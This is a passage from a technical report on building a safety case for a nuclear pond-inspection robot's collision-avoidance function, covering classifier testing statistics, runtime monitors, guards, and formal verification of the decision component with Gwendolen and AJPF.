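It would be simpler still to take the classifier out of the safety function. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) propose an architecture called Safe-ROS, in which an intelligent control system handles routine operation and an independent safety system oversees it. The safety system is made up of functions that engineers can formally verify, and they demonstrated one such function on an AgileX Scout Mini robot inspecting a nuclear environment. On the pond robot, the classifier would help with navigation but have no vote in the safety function.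 The function would lose the detections that only the classifier makes, which may be valuable in practice even though the safety case does not rely on them, but it would also avoid the classifier's false alarms. Unless tests showed that the extra detections prevented more accidents than the false alarms caused, a function without the classifier would be easier to defend.

### Testing the separation between the parts

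If the classifier keeps its vote, the developer has to show that it cannot make the rest of the function fail. Winther and Fredriksen list a similar requirement for AI that works alongside conventional control logic, and consider it a familiar but not trivial problem. Anderson addresses it in *The SIS, of which the SIF is part, is adequately safe*, which considers the parts in terms of diversity, independence and segregation. Diverse parts do the same job in different ways, so one cause is less likely to make them all fail. Independent parts do not make each other fail. Segregated parts are physically separated by distance or a barrier.

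Anderson describes the collision sensor as diverse from and independent of the classifier, but only partially segregated from it. How diverse it is depends on the type of sensor. Lidar, like a camera, needs light to pass through the water, so the same sediment could defeat both. Ultrasound would avoid that weakness. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) treats a shared principle of operation as a dependency in its own right. The collision sensor and the camera also serve the robot's other tasks, so the developer has to show that the collision sensor cannot be busy with mapping when the robot nears a wall.

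The classifier's signals reach the decision component through an opto-isolator, which carries them as light across an electrically insulating gap. This prevents a damaging voltage in the classifier's circuits from reaching the decision component. It does not protect against a signal that is electrically normal but wrong, or against a stream of messages that keeps the decision component busy. Those require limits on what the decision component's program accepts and how long it spends on each input.

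Anderson relies on formal verification to show that the collision sensor and its timer can override the classifier. The sensor's report of an obstacle must override the classifier's "clear", and this is the only override that a one-out-of-two vote allows. If the sensor's "clear" could also cancel the classifier's alarm, the classifier's vote would have no effect.

A proof could show that the program always chooses avoidance after the sensor reports an obstacle, whatever the classifier reports. Proving that it does so quickly enough is harder. Anderson and Dennis knew of no tool that could check timing limits directly on the code of such a program. The condition that the classifier never delays the sensor therefore depends on the timer. A real design should include the timer from the start or have other evidence for the response time.

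**Power and enclosure.** The decision component sits in the same compartment as the collision sensor and shares its power source and the circuits that regulate the supply (power conditioning). The function needs both parts to work, and separate supplies would not let either one replace the other, so this arrangement is less harmful than it may appear.

The motors are a greater concern. They draw on the same power source as the electronics but have their own conditioning. If the source fails, the propellers stop, but if only the conditioning for the electronics fails, the sensor and decision component could lose power while the motors keep running. The developer would have to show that the motors switch off when their commands stop, and that a low voltage cannot make the sensor indicate clear water.

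Anderson states that the robot has no diverse means of making decisions and relies on formal verification instead. Because the decision component also runs the rest of the robot, it is not independent of the other safety functions. *All hazards are tolerable and ALARP holistically*, another page of the case, identifies the decision component as a single point of failure.

A proof about the program would not cover a processor fault or an incorrect requirement. The runtime monitors offer some protection because they use conventional software on separate and different hardware, according to *Runtime Monitors and a WDT are implemented*. They can stop the robot after a bad decision but cannot choose a better manoeuvre.

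ONR generally expects at least two diverse systems to protect against faults that occur more than once in a thousand years, and the pond robot faces two demands a year for each hazard. Anderson defends the design by pointing to the low dose, and gives the same reason for not applying the single failure criterion, the principle that a safety function should survive the failure of any one part. ONR accepts a proportionate approach, but this defence would weaken if the dose estimate rose.

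**The controller and motors.** The conventional controller has no backup either. It has no electrical connection to the classifier and takes commands only from the decision component. This isolation protects it from electrical faults but not from a bad command. Anderson argues that the motors don't need a backup means of propulsion because the safe state is to remove power. That is reasonable if the power can always be removed. Because a motor drive can fail with its output on, it needs a separate switch upstream. The switch has to cut both motors, since a single running propeller would spin the robot.

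Together, these arrangements protect the collision sensor much better from electrical faults in the classifier than from bad or late information. Anderson concludes that the function is "adequately" diverse, independent and segregated, but concedes that this is not entirely true for Autonomy and Verification. That may be enough for a dose below 2 mSv, provided the developer closes the gap in timing.

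### Adding a timer or a guard

For doses between 2 and 20 mSv, Anderson suggests that the robot may need one or both of two additions, which protect against different failures. The vote could start a timer that cuts power to the propellers if the robot has not avoided the obstacle before time runs out. The designer could also fit the whiskers of Method 1 alongside Method 2.

| What goes wrong | Timer | Whisker guard |
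| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sensors miss the wall | Never starts | Cuts the power on contact |
| The decision component freezes after a detection | Cuts the power when time runs out | Cuts the power on contact |
| The robot turns towards a second wall that neither sensor detects | May reset once the first wall is out of view | Cuts the power on contact |
| A false alarm persists in open water | Stops the robot unnecessarily | Does nothing unless the robot touches something |

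The timer is cheap and mainly protects against failures of the decision component, but it can interrupt a slow manoeuvre that would have worked. Suppose the robot detects a wall three metres away while moving at 0.3 metres per second, and coasts for one and a half metres after losing power. The timer has to act within five seconds, so it would stop the robot partway through a careful turn that takes six. The designer could allow more time by slowing the robot or extending the sensor's range.

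The guard protects against more failures because it does not depend on either sensor or on the decision component, but it also restricts the robot more. According to *The guard is simple*, the whiskers can react in time only if the propellers stay below a certain speed. A magnet and sensor on the shaft count the rotations, and a simple circuit cuts the power if the count is too high. This speed limit makes the robot survey more slowly even when it never touches anything. The robot also stops at every contact, including a gentle one during close inspection of a wall.

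Anderson claims a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for the guard when it is the only protection, but admits that this would be difficult to reach even with SIL 4 switches and relays in a one-out-of-four arrangement, in which any one of four channels can cut the power. Anderson suggests adding another safety function, a short-range analogue sonar that faces the direction of travel and also cuts the power. As a backup to Method 2, the guard could have a much higher pfd and still prevent most of the remaining accidents, as long as the two failed largely independently.

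If the developer can afford only one addition, the guard is the better choice, since the timer does nothing when both sensors miss the wall. Anderson thinks ONR might consider the guard practicable even at doses below 2 mSv, so the ALARP duty could require it at the dose already assumed. Anderson and Dennis note that a developer who uses both methods would have to merge the methods' separate arguments into one.

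### Monitoring the conditions the sensors work in

A guard reacts after a collision has begun, but monitors can act earlier by stopping the robot when it enters conditions where its sensors are likely to fail. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, divides the automatic monitoring of AI into three types.

*Environment monitors* check that conditions are within the range the developers designed the AI for. On the pond robot, an instrument that measures cloudiness could end the survey if the water became murkier than in the tests. This would be useful even without a claim for the classifier, because fewer misses mean fewer demands. It would also help keep the collision sensor within its tested conditions.

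Adelard warns that judging automatically whether an image meets the intended conditions may be infeasible with current technology. It suggests setting narrower conditions that an instrument can check, or changing the surroundings, for example by adding lights. Software can also be trained to recognise images unlike those in the training set, but it depends on the training data in the same way as the classifier, and Adelard advises against relying on it heavily.

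*Health monitors* check for signs of uncertainty in the AI, such as a low confidence score. Adelard advises against treating such a score as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation. If a classifier reports "no obstacle" with 99% confidence, the developer cannot infer a 1% miss rate. The pond robot case also has a "health monitor", but according to *SIF Functional and Non Functional Description*, it checks for departures from the robot's normal internal operating state.

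*Behaviour monitors* keep the AI's outputs, or the machine's actions, within limits known to be safe. A geofence that kept the robot two metres from the walls would prevent many demands if the robot could determine its position without the camera. But it would leave a two-metre strip around the pond unmapped.

Adelard recommends choosing an operating range where the system is safe and its developers have shown that it works. A system can meet one condition without the other. A robot in the middle of an empty pond has nothing to hit, even though its classifier may work badly in the murky water. Beside a wall in clear water, the classifier may work well, but a single miss could cause an accident. Adelard adds that the region where the system has been shown to work rarely has a sharp boundary, and that unexpected failures can occur well inside it.

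Every monitor also reduces the time the robot spends working. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) measured this for a system that uses camera images to help land aircraft. When different types of monitor were combined, their safety gains nearly added up, but the system became less available as the number of monitors grew. In a pond full of sediment, a strict monitor might reject most images and leave the robot idle for much of the survey.

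The designer must also decide what happens after a monitor intervenes. Adelard expects the system to enter a safe state or hand over to something else, usually a person, because conventional equipment can seldom do the AI's job. The pond robot is partly an exception, since a sonar can detect a wall without recognising what it is. But once the power is off, someone has to restart or retrieve the robot. That may bring workers back to the edge of the pond, where the robot was supposed to let them spend less time.

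## Evidence for the image classifier

The developer has to test the image classifier even if the safety case claims no reliability for it. The rate of two demands a year, derived earlier from 200 approaches, holds only if the classifier detects the obstacle on 99 approaches out of 100. The developer also needs an upper limit on false alarms, because an unnecessary turn can cause a collision.

The limit on false alarms follows from the accident target. If, as assumed earlier, one unnecessary turn in 10,000 ends in a harmful collision, ten such turns a year would account for all of the stricter target of one accident in 1,000 years. A robot that surveys for 100 hours a year would reach that limit with one false alarm every ten hours, or one in 36,000 images at one image a second. About 30 hours in open water without a false alarm would support that rate at 95% confidence. A developer who allocated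 only a tenth of the accident target to false alarms would need about 300 hours.

A classifier typically produces a score and reports an obstacle when that score exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on workshops in which regulators and nuclear companies examined proposed uses of AI, developers need to consider this balance when they write the requirements. The developer then has to demonstrate that the classifier meets the limits on misses and false alarms at the same threshold.

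Suppliers often report two other measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the classifier detects. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and it depends heavily on the share of test images that show an obstacle. For example, if a classifier detects 99% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on one empty image in 1,000, its precision is 99.9% when half the test images show an obstacle. In a pond where only one image in 1,000 shows an obstacle, its precision is about 50%.

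### Missed approaches and missed images

An approach counts as a miss only if no image triggers avoidance in time, so the robot can miss the wall in one image and still avoid it if the classifier detects it in the next. In the earlier example, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second had one second to react after its sensor detected the wall. If the wall comes into the camera's view at the same distance, a camera taking five images a second gives the classifier five chances to detect it, ignoring processing time.

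If the classifier misses the wall in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the wall in all five images is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. If the misses are fully correlated, so that it detects the wall in all five images or in none, the probability is 10%. The failure rate per approach differs by a factor of 10,000 even though the error rate per image is the same.

Real approaches fall between these extremes, and even a small amount of correlation can greatly increase the failure rate. Suppose nine approaches in ten are through clear water, where the classifier misses 5% of images, and the rest are through murky water, where it misses 55%. The average miss rate is still 10%. Even if the misses within each approach are independent, the classifier fails on 0.5% of approaches, 500 times the rate under full independence, and nearly all of those failures are in murky water.

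A thousand images from 20 approaches therefore amount to only 20 tests.

### How many approaches to test

If the classifier's true pfd is *p*, it passes *n* independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer needs enough tests to make a full pass unlikely for a classifier that is no better than *p*. For a confidence level *C*, the probability of such a pass must be no more than 1 − *C*:

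(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The last column below shows how long the tests at 95% confidence would take at 200 approaches a year.

| pfd to support | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | Time at 200 approaches a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 2 months |
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 1.5 years |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 15 years |
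| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 150 years |

At 95% confidence, the number of tests needed is close to 3 ÷ *p*, so a claim ten times stronger needs about ten times as many tests. For the pond robot, 299 failure-free approaches would support a claim of two demands a year. 29 would be enough to support a claim of 20 a year, the rate that follows from ONR's limit on credit for low-integrity systems.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. A classifier exactly at the limit would pass at most one time in 20. This does not mean that the tested classifier has a 95% probability of being better than the limit, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

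A good classifier can easily fail a test that allows no misses. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 approaches without a miss. A developer can plan for this by running a longer test that allows a few misses. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 473 approaches with one miss allowed, 628 with two, or 773 with three. The developer has to choose the number of allowed misses in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good enough would make the stated confidence too high.

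### Conditions behind the formula

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the conditions of use, that there are correct answers to compare against, and that the classifier stays the same throughout.

Thirty approaches on one afternoon are not fully independent tests, because they share the same light and sediment. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 30 approaches on each of ten days and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The 300 approaches are then equivalent to about 44 independent ones, which support a pfd of roughly 7%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent approaches would support. Spreading the tests over more days would help more than running extra tests on the same days.

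**Conditions of use.** Each kind of approach has to appear in the test as often as it will in the pond. Adelard notes that data matching normal operation contains few unusual events, so developers may deliberately include more of the situations in which a failure would be most dangerous. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the developer has to weight the results for each kind of situation by how often it occurs before using the pass rate to estimate the pfd.

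**Correct answers.** If the people who label the test images overlook the same sediment-covered pipe as the classifier, the classifier's miss is counted as a success. Labelling is also slow. Adelard points out that a person generally has to define or review the expected result of every test case, which limits how many tests are practical. Because the pond's walls don't move, a separate positioning system could record when the robot was close to one, without anyone judging the images. Floating debris would still need a human label.

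A developer who finds a miss will want to retrain the network, but retraining can change its behaviour on every input, including images it previously classified correctly. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. The count of failure-free tests applies only to an unchanged classifier, so it goes back to zero after retraining. The count also stops being good evidence if conditions in the pond drift after deployment.

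Testers of conventional software can save effort by concentrating on boundary values, such as the shortest and longest distances a sensor should accept, and inferring that the program behaves predictably between them. Adelard finds this inference unreliable for learned components, where defects have appeared far from any expected boundary. For example, a classifier that detects a wall at 1 metre and 3 metres may still miss it at 2 metres.

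Another common shortcut is to split one collection of images into a training set and a test set. Good results on the test set show that the network has learned what the images in that collection have in common. If nobody photographed the pond in winter, neither set contains winter images, so the test can't measure how well the network classifies them.

### Working back from a failure budget

Developers mostly measure a neural network's performance per image, so they need a way to relate the target for the whole function to a target for each image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, did this for a system that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs in camera images and warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches one.

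The calculation starts with the severity of a missed warning, which counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking out for signs. Aviation guidance allows minor failures at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. An analysis of how the system's parts can fail sets the network's share of that rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Earlier work used the aircraft's speed, its braking distance and the pilots' reaction time to establish that the network gets 12 images in which to find the sign.

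Pai then chose a rule for combining the images: the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of failure for any miss rate per image. A miss rate of 12.4% just meets the budget, and Pai set the requirement at 10%, which leaves some margin. At 10%, the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget.

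The next question is how many images it takes to check the 10%. Pai used Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

number of samples ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2ε²

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the measurement and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai set ε at 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ at 0.001, so the bound requires 26,393 independent samples. The bound is pessimistic because it makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, and other methods could justify fewer samples.

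The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent, since consecutive images from a moving camera are correlated, as Pai acknowledges. If the misses were fully correlated, a network that met the 10% limit per image would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai answers that the binomial model only sets the requirements, and that the developer must verify the finished component on realistic image sequences, against both the limit per image and the budget for the whole detection. That is reasonable, but it brings back the original burden of testing, because showing 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly at 95% confidence would take 14,978 taxi operations without a missed sign.

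For the pond robot, the method is most useful for choosing how many detections should trigger a turn. As an example, we use the five images from before, a target of one missed approach in 100, and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 images, and we assume independence.

| Detections needed out of five | Highest miss rate per image that meets the target | Chance of a false alarm in five images |
| --- | --- | --- |
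| One | 40% | 0.5% |
| Two | 22% | 0.001% |

Requiring a second detection makes false alarms 500 times rarer, but it also tightens the limit on misses. Correlation would reduce the benefit, because a reflection that looks like a wall in one image will probably look like a wall in the next. Pai's method does not yet cover false alarms, and Pai concedes that this makes its requirements too optimistic.

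### Weighting errors by how often each view occurs

An earlier method works in the opposite direction, from measurements of the network to a reliability figure. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, proposed a model that combines the operational profile with tests of how the network responds to small changes in an image. They believed it was the first model to use both. It gives the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input.

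The model divides the space of possible images into small cells and adds up their contributions:

probability of misclassification = sum over all cells of (chance that the next image falls in the cell × chance that the network misclassifies an image from that cell)

In a simplified example with three large cells instead of many small ones, clear water makes up 70% of images and has an error rate of 0.1%, murky water makes up 25% with an error rate of 2%, and direct glare makes up 5% with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 0.07% + 0.5% + 1.5%, or about 2.1%. Glare is the rarest condition but causes most of the errors, so the developer would do best to address it first, perhaps with a lens filter.

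In the full method, the developer makes each cell so small that all the images in it should have the same correct label. This relies on the observation that, in real image collections, the pixels in pictures of different things differ by at least a minimum amount. The developer then uses operating data to estimate how often images fall in each cell, tests the classifier on random variations within the cell, and combines the results, including their uncertainty.

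Dong and colleagues first tried this on artificial datasets of points in a square, where they could examine every cell.

| Dataset | Cells | Error on the test set | Average error, all cells weighted equally | Error weighted by operational profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

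In the main example, the weighted error is higher than the unweighted average because the network's mistakes were in a region where data points were common. The model was meant to capture this effect.

However, all three weighted estimates are below the ordinary test error, in one case by a factor of almost ten. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks being very stable under small changes. The treatment of cells that contain no data probably contributes too. Nobody knows the correct label for such a cell, so the method takes a vote among the network's own answers. If the network is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the method records almost no error there. An assessor should be wary of using the lower figure in a safety case when the ordinary test gives a higher one.

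Images need further approximations because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues compressed each image to a few numbers with a second neural network, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and tested only a sample of cells. They applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that surveys a tank and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. This is close to the pond robot's task, but they removed images that contained more than one object, which would exclude a pond image showing both a wall and a floating drum.

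They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which exposes the network to deliberately altered images to make it more stable. Adversarial training improved the estimated reliability of the underwater robot. For a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, it lowered average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability estimates showed that it could do more harm than good. A developer therefore can't assume that making a network more stable will also make it more reliable.

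The whole procedure gives an error rate per image, and the model assumes that successive images are independent. The pond robot's developer would still have to convert this error rate to a rate per approach, which raises the correlation problem described above.

### What robustness proofs add

Some tools replace the random variations with a mathematical proof. They take one image and prove that no change below a certain size, such as altering every pixel's brightness by up to 2%, can change the network's answer. Engineers call this property local robustness. For the pond robot, such a proof could show that ordinary camera noise won't make the network miss a wall it detected in the original image.

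A proof of robustness does not show that the network's answer is correct. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, which is perfectly robust and useless. If a network misses a wall in one image and is robust around that image, it will also miss the wall in all the slightly different images nearby. A robustness result therefore supports a reliability claim only when someone has established the correct label for the region of images it covers.

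The regions are also small. Drifting sediment, a clouded camera window or a view from half a metre closer changes an image far more than a 2% shift in brightness. Even with a proof for each of 10,000 stored images, the robot's next image would probably fall outside every proved region. Exact methods also become impractical as networks and images get larger. Dong and colleagues suggest using proofs within their model where available. Because a proved region is usually smaller than a cell, a cautious assessor would count the rest of the cell as misclassified.

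Proofs give stronger evidence about the software that runs the network than about the network itself. Adelard notes that static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can show that the code has no run-time errors such as division by zero. This would help show that the classifier won't stop running partway through an approach, whether or not it classifies the images correctly.

### Statistical tests for driverless trains

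The most ambitious claim for a camera-based detector concerns freight trains that run with no staff on board and have to detect obstacles on open track. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) concluded that such a system could already be certified with fewer than 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures an hour, a rate they consider acceptable for SIL 3.

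They analyse the trained network's layers mathematically to divide the possible images into classes, then use statistical tests based on those classes to estimate the remaining error probability, with an upper confidence limit. They think testers who ignore the network's internal structure can't show that their tests cover it adequately. Adelard, by contrast, considers black-box testing one of the few ways to examine most trained networks.

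The low hazard rate comes from combining three modules, each with two channels, rather than from a single network. The train continues only if all three modules agree, and any disagreement puts it in a safe state, so an obstacle goes undetected only when every module misses it. If each module independently missed one obstacle in 100, all three would miss one in a million. If a tenth of those misses had a cause that affected all three modules, such as fog, all three would miss about one in 1,000.

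The claim therefore depends heavily on the channels failing independently, which is hard to show for cameras pointing down the same track. Peleska and colleagues also limited the claim to speeds of up to 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. They considered a trustworthy safety case infeasible for high-speed passenger trains. Their calculation can leave some probabilities open until they are measured in experiments.

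Like Method 2 of the pond robot case, the railway architecture uses machine learning only for perception and conventional components for the rest. But Method 2 has only one classifier, so the railway result does not support a similar figure for it.

### Whether a larger test set helps

All these methods need test data that represents the conditions of use. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue that developers in many domains can't obtain such data. Statistical error bounds are reliable for random samples, but image collections are rarely random. Their makers choose a list of categories and fill each one with whatever pictures they can find or take. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and its results are accurate only under assumptions that are very hard to check, such as that the selection within each category is close to random.

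Researchers assembled new test sets for two well-known image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Networks that had done well on the original tests did much worse on the new ones.

Testing more images does not solve this problem if they are chosen in the same way. In the earlier example, a test set with too many clear images gave a miss rate of 1%, while the true rate in the pond was 4.5%. With a million such images, chosen independently, the developer could report 1% with a margin of only 0.02 percentage points, but this estimate would still be 3.5 percentage points too low.

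Goldman and Tsotsos also stress, less persuasively, how many images are possible. They quote a cautious estimate that a camera could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different pictures at a resolution of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, so any test set is a vanishing fraction of them. But the number of possible images does not appear in the formula for failure-free tests. If the test images are a random sample, having more possible images doesn't mean more tests are needed, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country.

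They recommend that developers examine how a network reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy scores. That would be valuable, but it is not yet practical for a safety case. Adelard finds that current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output.

Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception that suits the pond robot well. When a fixed process generates the images, a developer can collect everything it produces over a period. Their example is every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, which can serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year. A robot with one camera in one pond is similar. If the developer records every approach during a year of surveying, nobody has chosen which ones to include. The evidence would apply only to that pond, and a second pond with different lighting would need its own tests.

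### How much reliability a developer can claim

Published opinion on learned components ranges from near-rejection to cautious support. Adelard concluded in March 2026 that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, whether measured in failures per demand or per year. It called the difficulties "effectively insurmountable" with current technology, except in the simplest applications. Its main reasons are that AI components lack a full specification and that testing can cover only a small share of possible inputs.

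These problems affect both legs of the UK justification for safety software. For Production Excellence, good practice in machine learning is still changing, and even an exemplary process has limited value if engineers can't trace a requirement to anything in the trained network. The Independent Confidence Building Measures are largely limited to black-box testing of the network.

Adelard leaves open the use of AI at nuclear sites. An operator might justify this use by showing that the rest of the system tolerates the AI component's failures or prevents them from causing harm. Alternatively, the operator might show that using AI removes more risk than it adds, provided the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

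In April 2026, ONR was more hopeful about complete systems. It examined supervised learning for narrow tasks and found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with UK regulation. It also reported signs that a suitable architecture might make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. ONR said these findings were not a formal regulatory position.

The developers' own targets in those trials were modest, and every application had a further check.

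| Task | Performance figure | What else protects against errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding defects in X-ray images of welds | 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews all images with such defects and a sample of the cleared ones |
| Judging how runny waste sludge is from video of falling drops | At least two correct results in every set of three drops | Qualified staff decide how full to fill the container |
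| Recognising particular items in mixed waste | About 80% detection at present | A separate gamma detector checks the items that the AI identifies |

The target for welds is the existing industry standard for this kind of inspection. By the formula above, detecting 29 out of 29 defects would be enough to meet it. Finding 29 defects that represent those in real welds is harder. ONR notes that defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so developers may have to consider synthetic images or data from other applications. The objection from Goldman and Tsotsos then fully applies. The weld developers also had no images of sound welds in their training or test sets, so their tests could not measure how often the system would raise false alarms on sound welds.

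The waste-sorting figure has a different weakness. The gamma detector checks items that the AI has picked out, so it may not catch the ones that the AI overlooks. The existing manual process has no recorded cases of waste sent to the wrong category, and the developers want to keep that record, which a component that detects 80% of items can't do on its own.

A target for welds gives a sense of scale for collision avoidance, though it does not transfer directly. If the classifier missed one approach in ten, a single well-made conventional system could still limit the pond robot to one accident in ten years, but not to one in 1,000 years.

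A modest claim is easier to support for the pond robot because its classifier has one narrow task and works in one place, with walls at known positions. If light and sediment change mainly from day to day, each day of testing might count as roughly one independent test. A pfd of 0.1 would then take a month of failure-free testing, 10⁻² about ten months, and 10⁻³ more than eight years, during which the camera, the water and probably the classifier itself would change. Adelard's verdict is therefore convincing for the figures of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ that developers claim for good conventional software. Direct testing could support a claim of 0.1, and may be able to support 10⁻², although the operator would still have to persuade ONR that the development process was sound.

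To collect this evidence, the robot has to operate in the pond before anyone has shown that its classifier is reliable. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as operating experience accumulates. The developer could fit the whisker guard from Method 1, keep the speed low enough that an impact could do no damage, and log every approach that the classifier missed. At 200 approaches a year, each on a different day or in clearly different conditions, a first year without a miss would support a miss rate of 1.5%, or three demands a year.

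## Evidence for the formally verified decision component

*Autonomy and Verification* gives Anderson's figure for the decision component as 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures a year. The figure is based on formal verification and runtime monitors. The verification searches every possible run of the program for one that breaks a stated requirement.

### Beliefs, plans and actions

Anderson proposes writing the decision component in Gwendolen, a research language for programs that choose actions by applying rules to stored facts. Gwendolen follows the belief-desire-intention model. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) explains that this model began as an account of human practical reasoning. In a program, the model's terms refer to ordinary data. A *belief* is a stored fact, such as "the sonar reports an obstacle", and it may be wrong. A *goal* is a state the program has to bring about, and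 an *intention* is a goal for which it has selected a plan.

The programmer writes the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a guard (a condition that must also hold) and a list of actions. On the pond robot, two plans could implement the one-out-of-two vote:

```
+sonar_obstacle  : {True} <- turn_away;
+camera_obstacle : {True} <- turn_away;
```

The plus sign means the program has just added the belief. The guard `{True}` always holds, so the robot turns away whenever either belief appears.

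Other code has to supply these beliefs. For example, a sonar returns a distance in metres, and a routine must compare it with a limit before adding `sonar_obstacle`. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) assigns this conversion to a separate component called an abstraction engine. If that component confused centimetres with metres, the agent would apply its rules correctly to false beliefs.

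### Searching every run

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is the model checker for Gwendolen programs. It extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs Java programs in a special virtual machine (the software that executes Java code). Whenever the program could continue in more than one way, the tool saves the state, follows one branch, and later returns to follow the others. AJPF runs the program's own code, whereas most model checkers examine a simplified model of the program. This avoids errors introduced by the model but makes the search much slower.

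The developer does not need a model of the pond, because AJPF can try every combination of inputs at each step, including any that would never occur in the water. Three yes-or-no inputs give eight combinations per decision cycle and more than a billion possible sequences over ten cycles. AJPF need not follow them all, because it can abandon a branch when the program returns to a state it has already examined. But the search still grows quickly as inputs are added, and twenty inputs give about a million combinations per cycle.

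The developer writes the requirement as a formula in temporal logic, which describes how facts change during a run:

□(B sonar_obstacle → ◇A turn_away)

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". B marks a belief the program holds, and A marks the last action it took. The formula means that whenever the program believes that the sonar reports an obstacle, it must eventually turn away.

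The two plans above satisfy this formula. Now suppose a programmer wants fewer unnecessary turns and changes the first plan so that the robot ignores the sonar when the classifier labels the scene as drifting sediment:

```
+sonar_obstacle : {~B sediment} <- turn_away;
```

AJPF would find a run in which the sonar reports an obstacle, the classifier reports sediment, and the robot never turns. It would then report the steps that led to this outcome.

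Dennis and colleagues point out that such guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects", so the formula holds even if the sonar misses the wall and the robot drives on. A developer can also narrow the search by assuming, for example, that a wall never vanishes between two readings, but someone must then support that assumption with evidence about the sensor. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes one way to keep track of such assumptions, in which each component has a written contract and AJPF checks that the decision program meets the guarantees in its own contract.

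### A five-centimetre rule on a real robot

Benjumea and colleagues used these tools for the safety system in Safe-ROS, which they demonstrated on the AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot with lidar. The robot runs the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes messages between its software components. A standard navigation package plans the route and issues velocity commands. A separate Gwendolen program monitors the lidar data and can override those commands. It must stop the robot immediately when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

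The whole program is one plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

Java code adds `too_close` when the shortest lidar reading falls below 0.05 metres. The plan then sends a stop signal and adds the belief `stopped`.

Benjumea and colleagues wrote the requirement in FRET, a tool that turns restricted English into temporal logic. AJPF cannot express time limits, so they replaced "immediately" with "eventually". They then used AJPF to verify the formula □(B too_close → ◇B stopped).

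This result is weaker than it looks, because the plan in the published code adds the belief `stopped` straight after sending the signal. The belief therefore shows only that the program issued a command, not that the wheels stopped turning. The formula would still hold if a programmer deleted `stop_moving`. Replacing B stopped with A stop_moving would catch that deletion, and taking `stopped` from a wheel sensor would tie the belief to the robot's motion.

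For the search, Benjumea and colleagues replaced the lidar code with a generator of random beliefs. The printed version generates `stopped` but never `too_close`. If the full version does the same, the condition in the formula never arises, and AJPF would accept even a program with no plans. Adding `too_close` to the random inputs would fix the check, and a program this short would almost certainly pass it.

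**The Dafny proofs.** A second piece of software sits between the navigation package and the wheels. It forwards velocity commands unless it has received a stop signal, in which case it sends a velocity of zero. Benjumea and colleagues wrote it in Python and then modelled its core logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Dafny automatically proved one statement about each of the model's three routines:

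- At the start, no stop request is active.
- A message on the stop channel sets the stop flag to the value in the message.
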